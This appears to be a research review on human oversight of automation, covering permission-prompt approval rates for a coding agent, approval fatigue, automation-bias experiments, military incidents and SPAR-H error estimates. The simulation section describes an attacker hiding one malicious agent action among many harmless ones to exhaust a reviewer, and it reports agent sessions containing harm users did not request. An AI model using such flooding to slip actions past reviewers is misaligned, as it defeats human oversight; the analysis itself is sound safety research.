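Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They analysed data from 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among L shapes. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for some people and in 50% for others. After a quarter of the searches, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect of rarity on misses. The result relies on people's reports of their own thoughts, and a target that appears 10% of the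 time is still far more common than a dangerous command. If the finding holds for developers, many of their misses are lapses of attention rather than a sensible response to low risk.

### Anthropic's test of command approval

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, whom the company hired through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

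Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 12% to 16%) blocked the command. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic commissioned the test and had an interest in its outcome, because it was arguing for replacing these prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. In an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic conceded that the check is arguably a step back for someone who carefully reviews every action. The 13.6% average could include a few such people.

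The testers' knowledge of commands is also unclear. They are professional testers in Anthropic's text but developers in the caption of its chart, which appears in Simon Willison's post of the same name (2026). Someone who rarely uses a command line might read a dangerous command carefully without recognising the danger.

Anthropic also reported that, in real use, Claude Code users approve 97% of individual permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

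A high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness. If 97 requests in 100 are safe and useful, a perfect reviewer approves 97%. The comparison with plans is also hard to interpret, since users may reject a plan simply because they want a different design, and plans also give them more information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) compares ways of asking for approval and finds that the most common kind of prompt, a raw command on a single line, gives the reviewer the least information.

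### Is it fatigue?

The fall in the blocking rate from 17% to 5%, most obviously explained by approval fatigue, accounts for only about 4% of the failures. If testers had blocked 17% of the commands throughout, they would have stopped about 179 instead of 143, preventing about 36 of the 910 approvals. The other 96% need a different explanation, unless testers developed the habit of approving within the first few prompts or brought it from earlier work with agents.

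The decline may reflect which testers remained rather than a change in anyone's behaviour. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the researchers never compared the same person early and late. For example, if 60% of testers read carefully and block 25% of dangerous commands, while 40% click quickly and block 5%, the overall rate is 17%. If the careful readers work slowly and stop before the 50th prompt, only the quick clickers remain, and the rate falls to 5% even though nobody has become less careful. These numbers are invented, but *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that some people are predictably better than others at finding rare targets. Randomising the dangerous command's position would not solve the problem, because someone who stops after 30 prompts cannot see a command at the 51st. Everyone would have to answer the same number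 of prompts.

Testers may also have adapted sensibly to prompts that were nearly all safe. Reading 1,000 commands at ten seconds each takes almost three hours. That is worthwhile if it prevents the loss of a company's customer records, but not if it prevents an error that takes a minute to undo. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites data showing that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to have changed how they supervise the agent rather than stopped supervising it. Yet some practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they had become less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts, and sometimes skipped review when short of time.

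*Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), a commentary, cites similarly ambiguous data from an analysis of more than 11,000 reviews of agents' work. Approval rates rose by 14.5 percentage points over time and comments fell by 22%, which could mean that reviewers stopped reading or that the agents' code improved.

The testers' false-alarm rate would help separate these explanations, but Anthropic did not publish it. Suppose the testers refused 3% of safe commands early on, which is the share of prompts that users reject in practice. The table shows what would happen to this false-alarm rate under three explanations for the decline.

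| Situation | Dangerous commands blocked | Safe commands refused |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the session | 17% | 3% |
| Later, if testers read as well but became less suspicious | 5% | 0.5% |
| Later, if testers approved about 70% of commands unread | 5% | 0.9% |
| Later, if testers became worse at telling commands apart | 5% | 3% |

Testers who approved commands unread may have had approval fatigue or been deliberately saving time. Those who were saving time should start reading again when they learn that danger has become more likely. The browser game described by scalex.dev suggests that expectations matter a great deal. Players knew that threats were coming, and about 34% of the commands were threats. They missed about a third of all threats but only 11.7% of the obviously destructive ones, whereas Anthropic's testers missed 86.4% of their clearly dangerous commands. The commands and players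 also differed, so rarity and surprise cannot explain the whole gap. Such alertness may not last. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects immediately after seeing an agent fail, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed a task correctly in between.

Low stakes could also explain part of the result. Testers' own files were not at risk, and they may have assumed, correctly, that nothing bad would happen. This would lower the blocking rate throughout the session, but would make it decline only if testers also became bored or more confident that the environment was safe. Raising the stakes would probably help only partly. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal rewards improved the detection of rare targets, but rarity still had a stronger effect. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, Wolfe argues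 that people have little voluntary control over the effect of rarity, even when they know that the search is important.

Anthropic found some evidence in real work by examining sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose between the two modes themselves and may have kept manual approval for riskier work, so the difference does not show that manual approval caused the higher rate. The 6.3% figure does show that people let some harm through even when their own projects are at stake.

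*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had allowed actions to run without a prompt, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative; some incidents involved both. The researchers think users turn prompts off because there are too many. If so, a test in which people still see every prompt understates the harm from frequent prompts, because it leaves out users who have turned them off.

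The evidence that approvals fail to stop dangerous commands is stronger than the evidence that approval fatigue is the cause. People seldom stopped a dangerous command they did not expect, and those who saw it late in a long session stopped it least often. The approval prompts may well have worn down their attention, but the experiment cannot establish this.

### Oversight as a limited capacity

If requests wear down a reviewer's attention, asking about more commands could make a system less safe. Turan (2026) explores this possibility in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, using a computer simulation with no human participants.

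In the simulation, an automatic guard gives each of an agent's actions a risk score. Actions below a threshold run immediately, and the rest go to a reviewer. The reviewer is perfect up to a certain number of requests, the capacity C, and then declines. For request number n, where n is greater than C, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (n − C), but never less than 0.2

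With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every danger up to the 25th request, 60% at the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

Dangerous actions can get through if the threshold is high, because the guard lets them run without review, or if it is low, because the reviewer is worn out by the time some of them arrive. Turan applied the model to 125 actions, 83 of which he had labelled as needing approval or blocking, and looked for the threshold that let through the fewest dangerous actions.

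| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Under the formula, asking about everything is worse because each extra request, once the reviewer is past capacity, lowers the chance of catching a later danger by two percentage points. Suppose the reviewer catches 60% of dangerous actions, and a company is deciding whether to ask about an action that has a 1% chance of being dangerous. Asking prevents an average of 0.006 dangerous actions. If one dangerous request is still to come, asking also raises the chance of missing it by 0.02. Assuming both dangers are equally serious, the extra request helps only if the action has more than about a 3% chance of being dangerous.

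An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In the simulation, a cautious guard sends 88% of routine actions to a reviewer with a capacity of 25 requests. After 50 harmless actions, the reviewer has seen about 44 requests, and the attack succeeds about 40% of the time. A guard that sends only 26% of routine actions keeps the reviewer within capacity until the attacker has added about 100 harmless actions. This delays the attack but does not prevent it, because the attacker can add more harmless actions.

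Turan acknowledges that the main result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way. He chose the fatigue curve himself instead of fitting it to data from people, and reviewers in the model never recover, although a break helped Mackworth's watchers. The simulated reviewers also start out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers blocked only 17% of dangerous commands early on. Dangerous actions are far more common among the 125 than in a developer's normal work, and one person decided which actions were dangerous. When Turan had a language model label the actions in the roles of three different reviewers, the labels agreed only moderately. The percentages in the table therefore can't be used to estimate how many requests a real engineer can handle.

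Sending reviewers fewer requests could help even if they never tire, because removing safe requests makes dangerous ones less rare. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 5 of them dangerous, and a filter automatically approves 90% of the safe ones but also approves one dangerous one. The reviewer then sees about 104 requests, and the share of dangerous ones rises from 0.5% to almost 4%. To make up for the dangerous request the filter approved, the reviewer has to catch at least 1.25 times as large a share of the dangerous requests they see as before. A reviewer who previously caught 13.6% would need to catch at least 17%.

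## Experiments on judging AI advice in limited time

A filter can send every request to the reviewer with a verdict attached, such as "probably safe", instead of approving safe requests itself. The reviewer then has to judge the filter's advice, as a doctor does when an AI tool has already analyzed a head scan. Good advice prevents errors, but a reviewer short of time may follow bad advice without checking it. Psychologists began to measure this risk in flight simulators in the 1990s.

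### Automated prompts in a flight simulator

In one of these experiments, 80 students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while they also watched a map and a set of gauges. If a gauge entered its red zone, they had ten seconds to press a button. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced when this happened and told them what to do. According to Linda Skitka's NASA report, *Automation*, the researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong, but said that the gauges and map were always right.

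The aid was right about 88 of 100 events. It failed to announce six others and gave a wrong instruction six times. A student could therefore show automation bias by missing an unannounced event (an omission error) or by following a wrong instruction (a commission error).

| What the aid did | Students with the aid | Students without it |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct prompt (88 events) | 94% correct | 82% correct |
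| Stayed silent (6 events) | Missed 41% | Missed 3% |
| Gave a wrong instruction (6 events) | Followed 65% | Not applicable |

The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when the true figure was 94%. Those who felt that it relieved them of responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

Even so, students responded correctly more often overall with the aid, about 89% of the time compared with 84% without it. The aid raised their accuracy by about 13 percentage points when it worked and lowered it by about 52 when it failed. If they had relied on it equally no matter how often it failed, it would have stopped being useful once it failed on about one event in five.

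In a later experiment with 144 students, Skitka found that pairs made as many omission and commission errors as people working alone, and that adding the word "Verify" to each instruction made no difference. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand reduced commission errors from 3.8 to 2.6 out of 6, but did not reduce omission errors.

Trained pilots made commission errors too. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which pilots received a false engine-fire warning. The researchers had reminded them that there were five other signs of a fire to check, but nearly all shut down an engine anyway. The same pilots later said that such a warning was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running, so caution probably doesn't explain the shutdowns.

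### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) compared people who had more time with people who had less, which the flight experiments did not do. Its participants were 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images of tissue. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells.

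Each expert judged 20 images alone and then, after a two-week break, judged the same images with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown. The AI system was real and was highly accurate on only about half of the images.

To measure reliance, the researchers compared how far an expert had moved from their first estimate with how far they still were from the AI's:

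reliance = distance moved / (distance moved + distance still remaining)

An expert who first said 20%, saw an AI estimate of 40% and settled on 30% would score 0.5. Ignoring the AI scores 0, and copying it scores 1.

| Measure | No time limit | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Average error when working alone (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI (percentage points) | 11.7 | 12.2 |
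| Average reliance on the AI | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Correct first judgements changed to match wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those 19 cases (percentage points) | 19.4 | 27.8 |

A judgement counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the tumour content that direct DNA sequencing requires. The experts replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one that matched the AI's in 38 of 560 cases (about 7%). Time pressure did not make this more common, but it did increase reliance on the AI, and errors were larger when experts followed bad advice under time pressure.

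The increase in reliance is the best-supported result on time pressure. The finding of larger errors is based on 19 cases in each condition, and those cases varied so much that the difference could easily be due to chance. AI support also seemed to reduce the effect of time pressure, which worsened experts' performance by 1.7 points when they worked alone and by 0.5 points when they had AI, but this difference was far from statistically significant.

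The AI round always came second, and no group repeated the task without AI. Pathologists often disagree about tumour percentages, and one who sees the same image two weeks later may well give a different answer without any advice. Some of the 38 reversals would therefore probably have happened anyway, and practice may explain part of the improvement with AI. The advice also led experts to correct 29 wrong judgements, fewer than the 38 that changed from right to wrong. It still reduced the average error, which is possible because an estimate can move closer to the truth without crossing the 25% threshold.

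Earlier experiments on whether time pressure changes how much people rely on automation produced conflicting results. Rosbach and colleagues cite one from 2008 in which people relied on it more when time was short, and one from 2022 in which they relied on it less.

### Cognitive surrender

In the pathology study, the AI's estimate was already on the screen, whereas in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) let people decide whether to ask an AI assistant for help. They studied cognitive surrender, their term for adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own reasoning.

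The participants solved seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10. Hidden instructions made the assistant, a version of ChatGPT, give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation.

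In the first experiment, 359 people worked either alone or with access to the assistant. Those with access consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones. People working alone solved 46% of the puzzles, while those with access solved 71% when the assistant was set to be right and 32% when it was set to be wrong. People with access were also more confident in their answers than people working alone (77% against 65%), although about half of the assistant's answers were wrong.

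"Surrender" may be too strong a word. Participants had no feedback, and someone used to a chatbot that solves such puzzles has good reason to trust it. They also did slightly better on average with the unreliable assistant than without it, at about 51% against 46%. Wrong advice could do less harm here than in the flight simulator, because students there rarely missed anything without the aid, while people often fell for the tempting answer to these puzzles on their own.

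In the second experiment, about half of the 485 participants had 30 seconds per puzzle. Everyone had the assistant for all but one puzzle.

| Percentage of puzzles solved | No time limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 47% | 33% |
| Regular users of the assistant, correct advice | 80% | 71% |
| Regular users of the assistant, wrong advice | 20% | 12% |

Here "regular" means that the person opened the chat on at least two puzzles. The time limit lowered accuracy in every row. Hurried users who received correct advice still scored far higher than people working alone, which is why Shaw and Nave describe the assistant as a buffer against time pressure. But people chose whether to use the chat regularly, so regular users may differ from others in ways that affect their scores.

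The time limit did not make people follow the assistant more. Among those who opened the chat, about the same share followed wrong advice with the limit (72%) as without it (75%), and the share who followed correct advice fell from 80% to 67%. One likely reason is that participants had to spend time typing a question and reading the reply, and the researchers counted late answers as wrong. The pathologists, by contrast, could copy a number in an instant. A time limit may therefore increase reliance mainly when following the advice is quicker than thinking the problem through.

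In the third experiment, with 450 people, about half earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the wrong advice, compared with 20% in the other group, and followed slightly more of the correct advice. So they were better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious. Regular users in this group still solved only 41% of the puzzles when the assistant was wrong.

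Shaw and Nave introduced payment and feedback together, so it is unclear which one helped. This matters in practice because an employer can pay a bonus, but an overseer often never learns whether a decision was right.

### How a time limit can help or hurt

A time limit made people less accurate on average in both studies, but it could in principle improve accuracy if it stopped them from overruling good advice.

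Suppose a doctor follows an AI tool's reading of a head scan without checking it in a share r of cases. In the rest, the doctor decides independently and is right with probability p. If the tool's error rate is e, then

doctor's accuracy = r(1 − e) + (1 − r)p

With plenty of time, the doctor follows the tool without checking its advice in half of all cases and is right in 85% of the others. Under a time limit, the doctor follows it without checking in 80% of cases and is right in 80% of the others. The limit raises the doctor's accuracy from 92.5% to 96% when the tool is right, because the doctor makes fewer needless changes, but lowers the doctor's accuracy from 42.5% to 16% when the tool is wrong.

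The table shows the result for 1,000 scans.

| | Tool wrong on 5% of scans | Tool wrong on 20% of scans |
|---|---|---|
| Correct readings by the tool alone | 950 | 800 |
| Correct readings by the doctor with plenty of time | 900 | 825 |
| Correct readings by the doctor under a time limit | 920 | 800 |
| Tool's errors corrected with plenty of time | 21 of 50 | 85 of 200 |
| Tool's errors corrected under a time limit | 8 of 50 | 32 of 200 |

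The same limit adds 20 correct readings if the tool is wrong on 5% of scans and subtracts 25 if it is wrong on 20%. It has no net effect at an error rate of about 12%.

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a problem with judging oversight by overall accuracy. With the better tool under the time limit, the doctor would catch fewer than half as many of the tool's errors as before, and catching them is the reason for having a doctor check the scans. Because accuracy would still rise, the hospital might conclude that the doctor was doing a better job. If most of the tool's errors were missed bleeds, the 20 extra correct readings might not be worth it.

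The AI's error rate can also change after a hospital has set its time limit. Rosbach and colleagues trained their AI system on one collection of breast cancer images, then used it on images from three collections, including one of colorectal cancer. They attribute its substantial errors on about half of the images to differences between the collections. A time limit that helps in the hospital where a tool was tested could do harm if a hospital with different scanners adopts both the tool and the limit.

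The formula also assumes that the doctor's errors are independent of the tool's. If the same blurred scans mislead both, the doctor will correct fewer errors than the table shows, with or without a time limit.

### Effort and attitudes to AI

People can accept bad advice even without time pressure. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 online participants checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. They had no time limit but still missed many errors. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves so that they could control the errors.

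Half of the participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the other half also had to enter the right one. Those who had to enter corrections rejected fewer figures, both wrong and correct. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but the difference disappeared in a statistical model that took participants' characteristics into account. The extra effort therefore seems to have made them more reluctant to object (a higher criterion, in signal detection theory) without making them worse at the task.

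Such a shift could matter more for overseers whose job is to stop dangerous actions than it did here. It fits the warning by Sterz and colleagues about making overseers file a report for each override, but suggests that this requirement would reduce unjustified objections as well as justified ones.

Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Beck and colleagues had surveyed 1,230 of the participants a week earlier. Those who were more sceptical of AI accepted fewer wrong figures and were more accurate overall, although they rejected more of the correct ones. Similarly, Shaw and Nave found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow the assistant's wrong answers.

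Suspicion helped in this experiment because four of the seven figures that counted towards the score were wrong. If only one figure in 20 had been wrong, the same suspicion might have led people to reject more correct figures than wrong ones. An employer should therefore not conclude that sceptics make better overseers in general.

Participants' knowledge also mattered. They caught 82% of errors that looked like typing mistakes and about 77% of figures copied from the wrong cell, but only 31% of errors they could spot only by understanding the reporting rules. The total time they spent was almost unrelated to their accuracy, which suggests that extra time does little for someone who does not understand the rules.

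A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate 10% of participants checking emissions figures had no clear effect. Shaw and Nave's third experiment, which seems to conflict with this result, paid participants for every correct answer and told them immediately when they were wrong. Most participants in the emissions experiment had little chance of winning the bonus and no way of learning from their errors.

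### Accountability

An employer could instead hold overseers accountable for their decisions. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested this with professional pilots in a simulator. Telling pilots that they would be held accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, were more likely to check the automation against other instruments and made fewer errors.

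The second result is weaker evidence because the researchers found it only when they went back over the data. Careful pilots may simply be the kind of people who feel accountable. If feeling accountable does make pilots careful, the experiment suggests that an announcement is not enough to make them feel accountable.

Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots tended to "remember" signs that had not been there. A pilot who had acted on a false fire warning, for example, might sincerely recall other evidence of a fire. Investigators who ask an overseer why they accepted an AI system's advice should therefore compare the answer with a record of what was on the screen.

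### Experts and lay participants

The percentages for pathologists and volunteers measure different things, so they don't show whether experts resist bad advice better. The pathologists reversed a correct judgement in 7% of all 560 estimates they made with AI, including those for which the advice was good. In the first puzzle experiment, people followed 80% of the wrong answers they received after asking for help.

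Suppose the AI system put a quarter of the images, or 140, on the wrong side of the 25% line. If the experts had first judged 100 of those correctly, 38 reversals would mean that bad advice had changed 38% of those correct judgements. This is still below the 80% for the puzzle solvers who asked for help, but they may have had no answer of their own.

Comparisons within a study are safer than comparisons between studies. Rosbach and colleagues found that more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, by about 0.06 on the scale from 0 to 1 for each step up in experience, such as from 5–10 years to 10–15. Pathologists who were more confident when working alone also relied on it slightly less. Relying less on an AI system protects people from its errors, but they also benefit less when it is right.

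Other research is less favorable to experts. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) concludes that both novices and experts become complacent about automation when they do several tasks at once, and that simple practice does not prevent this. A 2017 meta-analysis that Rosbach and colleagues cite found that wrong advice from clinical software made a wrong decision 26% more likely. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, found that studies disagree on whether experts show automation bias, even when the AI system plays the same role and suggests a single answer for the person to accept or reject. They attribute such contradictions partly to researchers who describe their tasks poorly or do not test the people who would use the system.

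Expertise probably helps most when it lets a person form an independent judgement quickly. A pathologist can do this from an image in seconds, whereas a pilot has to check several instruments to rule out a fire. If expertise does work this way, a hospital or company cannot rely on job titles or years of service to protect it from automation bias. It would have to test its own experts by giving them some wrong advice at their normal working pace and counting how often they abandon a judgement they had made correctly on their own.

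## Operator error in military and nuclear systems

In the experiments described so far, wrong answers put no lives at risk. Investigations of real incidents cover decisions that did, but each concerns a single event that cannot be repeated under controlled conditions. In two incidents in the 1980s, military officers had a few minutes to decide whether a signal on a computer system was an attack. Nuclear engineers have few accidents to learn from, so they estimate how often operators will fail, and they have compared some of their estimates with the performance of real crews in a simulator.

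### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes late. Military aircraft also used the airport. About seven minutes after take-off, the Vincennes shot the airliner down, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded the flight from the start, so investigators could compare the crew's reports with the data on their consoles.

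Fogarty (1988), in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*, the official US inquiry, found large differences.

| What the captain heard or believed | What the recordings and later analysis showed |
|---|---|
| The aircraft sent a code that Iranian F-14 fighters used | It sent only a civilian code |
| It was descending and speeding up | It was climbing, at a nearly constant 380 knots in the last minute |
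| It was not flying like an airliner, because it was off the centre of its route | It was 3 to 4 miles off centre in a corridor 20 miles wide |
| It was ignoring repeated warnings | The pilot was probably too busy to listen to the emergency frequency |

The false identification began with the range setting on the device that read aircraft identification codes. A crew member selected the aircraft as it left the airport, but the device kept receiving signals from the area around Bandar Abbas until someone moved its range by hand, which he did not do for almost 90 seconds. Atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far that day, so he probably picked up the code of a military aircraft on the ground.

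The reports of a descent are harder to explain, because they came mainly from a petty officer whose own console showed the altitude rising. Fogarty consulted a psychiatrist and a physiologist, and concluded that stress, fixation on a task and unconscious distortion of data "may have played a major role". On this account, the petty officer was convinced he was watching an F-14 and unconsciously made the evidence fit an attack, which the inquiry called "scenario fulfillment". Fogarty also suggested a simpler explanation, that the petty officer may have called out only the distance to the aircraft, which others took for its altitude, or may have confused the two numbers. The distance was falling, so "eleven, ten, nine" could have sounded like a descent. The inquiry did not settle which explanation was right, although popular accounts often treat the role of stress as proven.

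Several crew members recalled that the airliner was at about 7,800 feet at or before the launch, but according to the recordings, it passed that height 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell towards the sea. Like the pilots in the study by Mosier and colleagues who "remembered" signs of a fire, the crew members may have been sincere.

Captain Will Rogers learned of the possible threat about 3 minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. He was concentrating on the gunboats. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and a sharp turn to aim the other had thrown books and equipment to the floor. He had intended to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, but waited because the crew had detected no fighter radar. When an officer called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard. The large screens in front of him could not display altitude,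 so he relied on his air-warfare adviser for that information. The adviser passed on the reports of a descent without looking at his own console, which showed the correct altitude.

A nearby frigate, the Sides, tracked the same aircraft. Two of its crew recalled identifying it as an airliner, and the captain judged the aircraft to be no threat. This suggests that a crew could have reached the right answer from the available evidence, although the comparison is not entirely fair because the Sides was not in a gunfight and the aircraft was not heading for it.

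Senior officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal, and he censured the adviser for not checking it. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted this. He argued that, without the F-14 label, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" and Rogers would probably have treated it the same way. The defense secretary withdrew the censure. Fogarty found nobody culpable, but thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in the ship's computers.

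The American officers also blamed Iran for letting an airliner fly over a battle. *Tragedy Without Blame*, a 1988 comment piece in the Los Angeles Times, objected that this assumed Iran could alert its civilian airline to a brief naval clash extraordinarily quickly, and that nobody had presented evidence that it could.

If Crowe was right, the crew's criterion for treating an aircraft as hostile mattered more than the misreadings. That criterion had recently become easier to meet. After an Iraqi attack on the frigate Stark killed 37 sailors in May 1987, commanders received rules making clear that they did not have to be shot at before responding. Recent experience also gave crews reason to expect military aircraft rather than airliners. In the month before the shootdown, US ships in the region issued 150 challenges to aircraft, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners,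 although more than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the Gulf each week.

A rough calculation shows how much the certainty needed to justify firing depends on the lives at stake. Suppose a captain who counts every life equally must decide whether to shoot down an aircraft that could be either an attacking fighter or an airliner carrying 290 people. If a successful attack would kill 37 sailors, firing reduces expected deaths only if the aircraft is more than 89% likely to be hostile. The threshold falls to 42% if the attack would kill a crew of 400.

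### Stanislav Petrov

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the command centre for Oko, the Soviet satellite system that detected missile launches. The National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* notes that the Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier. Shortly after midnight, the system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. According to WGBH's *The Unsung Soviet Officer Who Averted Nuclear War* (2017), Petrov concluded after five minutes that something was wrong, and recorded a malfunction instead of reporting an attack. RFE/RL reports that a satellite had mistaken sunlight reflected from the tops of clouds for a launch, and that the program meant to filter out such errors had failed.

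No public recording exists to check Petrov's account, so the story depends largely on what he told journalists years later. He gave more than one reason for his decision. He said that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, which is a reason based on evidence. But he also insisted, WGBH reports, that he had acted more on gut feeling than on logic, and he recalled telling himself that he would not be the cause of a third world war. This last reason is moral, and it would have applied equally if the missiles had been real. If an officer would never report an attack, he would raise no false alarms, but the warning system would be useless.

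Petrov's decision seems to be an example of ethical readiness, because passing the alert on would have been safer for him. According to a press article held by the National Security Archive, he was certain nobody would have objected. Accounts of what followed differ. RFE/RL reports that his superiors first praised him, then reprimanded him over paperwork and reassigned him. According to the Wikipedia article *Stanislav Petrov*, he said he was neither rewarded nor punished. He believed that the false alarm had embarrassed senior officers and scientists. An organisation that reacts this way gives other officers little reason to speak up.

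People also disagree about whether Petrov prevented a war. The same Wikipedia article cites a 2006 statement by Russia's mission to the United Nations that several sources must confirm an attack before any nuclear retaliation. If that rule was in force and worked, ground radar would have exposed the error even if he had reported an attack. But his superiors would have had only minutes to wait for the radar, and many of them feared an American first strike at the time.

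### Judging decisions by how they turned out

The outcomes of the two incidents do not show that Petrov had better judgement than the crew of the Vincennes. Petrov later admitted that he had never been sure the alarm was false. If the missiles had been real, people would remember him as the officer who wasted his country's few minutes of warning on a hunch. Rogers might have received a medal for holding his fire as long as he did if the aircraft had been an F-14 on an attack run.

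Experts also let the severity of an outcome affect how they judge the decisions that led to it. In 1991, Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases in which patients had been harmed. Each case had two versions, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. The share of reviewers who rated the care as appropriate was 31 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent.

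The outcomes of the two incidents also suggest opposite rules. The computer data were right on the Vincennes and wrong in Petrov's command centre, so neither trusting the system nor trusting instinct would have worked both times. It is fairer to judge each person by what they could have checked before the deadline. Petrov could not get confirmation from ground radar for several minutes, whereas Rogers' adviser could have checked the altitude at a glance. Three other crew members supported the report of a descent, but Crowe noted that it was not clear they had reached this view independently, so their agreement may not have been additional evidence.

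A company that reviews its on-call engineers' decisions could avoid some of this bias by giving reviewers the logs without telling them what happened next. It should also review decisions that turned out well, because an engineer who lets a test continue without reading the alert will usually cause no harm.

### Putting numbers on operator error

Nuclear regulators need to know how likely an accident is, so engineers combine the probabilities that pumps, valves and other equipment will fail with the probability that operators will make errors. Estimating the probability of operator error is called human reliability analysis.

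One widely used method is SPAR-H, which Idaho National Laboratory developed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and described in a 2005 manual, NUREG/CR-6883. An analyst starts with a base error rate of 0.01 for diagnosis (working out what is wrong and what to do) or 0.001 for action (carrying out a step). The analyst then rates eight factors and multiplies the base rate accordingly. These are the multipliers for diagnosis.

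| Factor | If unfavourable | If favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Available time | Barely adequate ×10 | Extra ×0.1, expansive ×0.01 |
| Stress | High ×2, extreme ×5 | – |
| Complexity | Moderate ×2, high ×5 | Obvious diagnosis ×0.1 |
| Experience and training | Low ×10 | High ×0.5 |
| Procedures | Poor ×5, incomplete ×20, missing ×50 | Designed for diagnosis ×0.5 |
| Displays and controls | Poor ×10, missing or misleading ×50 | Good ×0.5 |
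| Fitness for duty | Degraded, for example by fatigue ×5 | – |
| Work processes | Poor ×2 | Good ×0.8 |

The method treats failure as certain if there is too little time to complete the task or the operator is unfit to do it.

Suppose an operator under extreme stress (×5) has barely enough time (×10) to diagnose a highly complex fault (×5). The combined multiplier is 250, and 0.01 × 250 = 2.5, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1. When three or more factors are unfavourable, SPAR-H therefore uses a correction, where p is the base rate and F is the combined multiplier:

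error probability = p × F / (p × (F − 1) + 1)

The result is 2.5 / 3.49, or about 0.72. The correction amounts to multiplying the odds of an error instead of its probability. A base rate of 0.01 means odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying by 250 gives odds of 250 to 99, which is a probability of about 72%.

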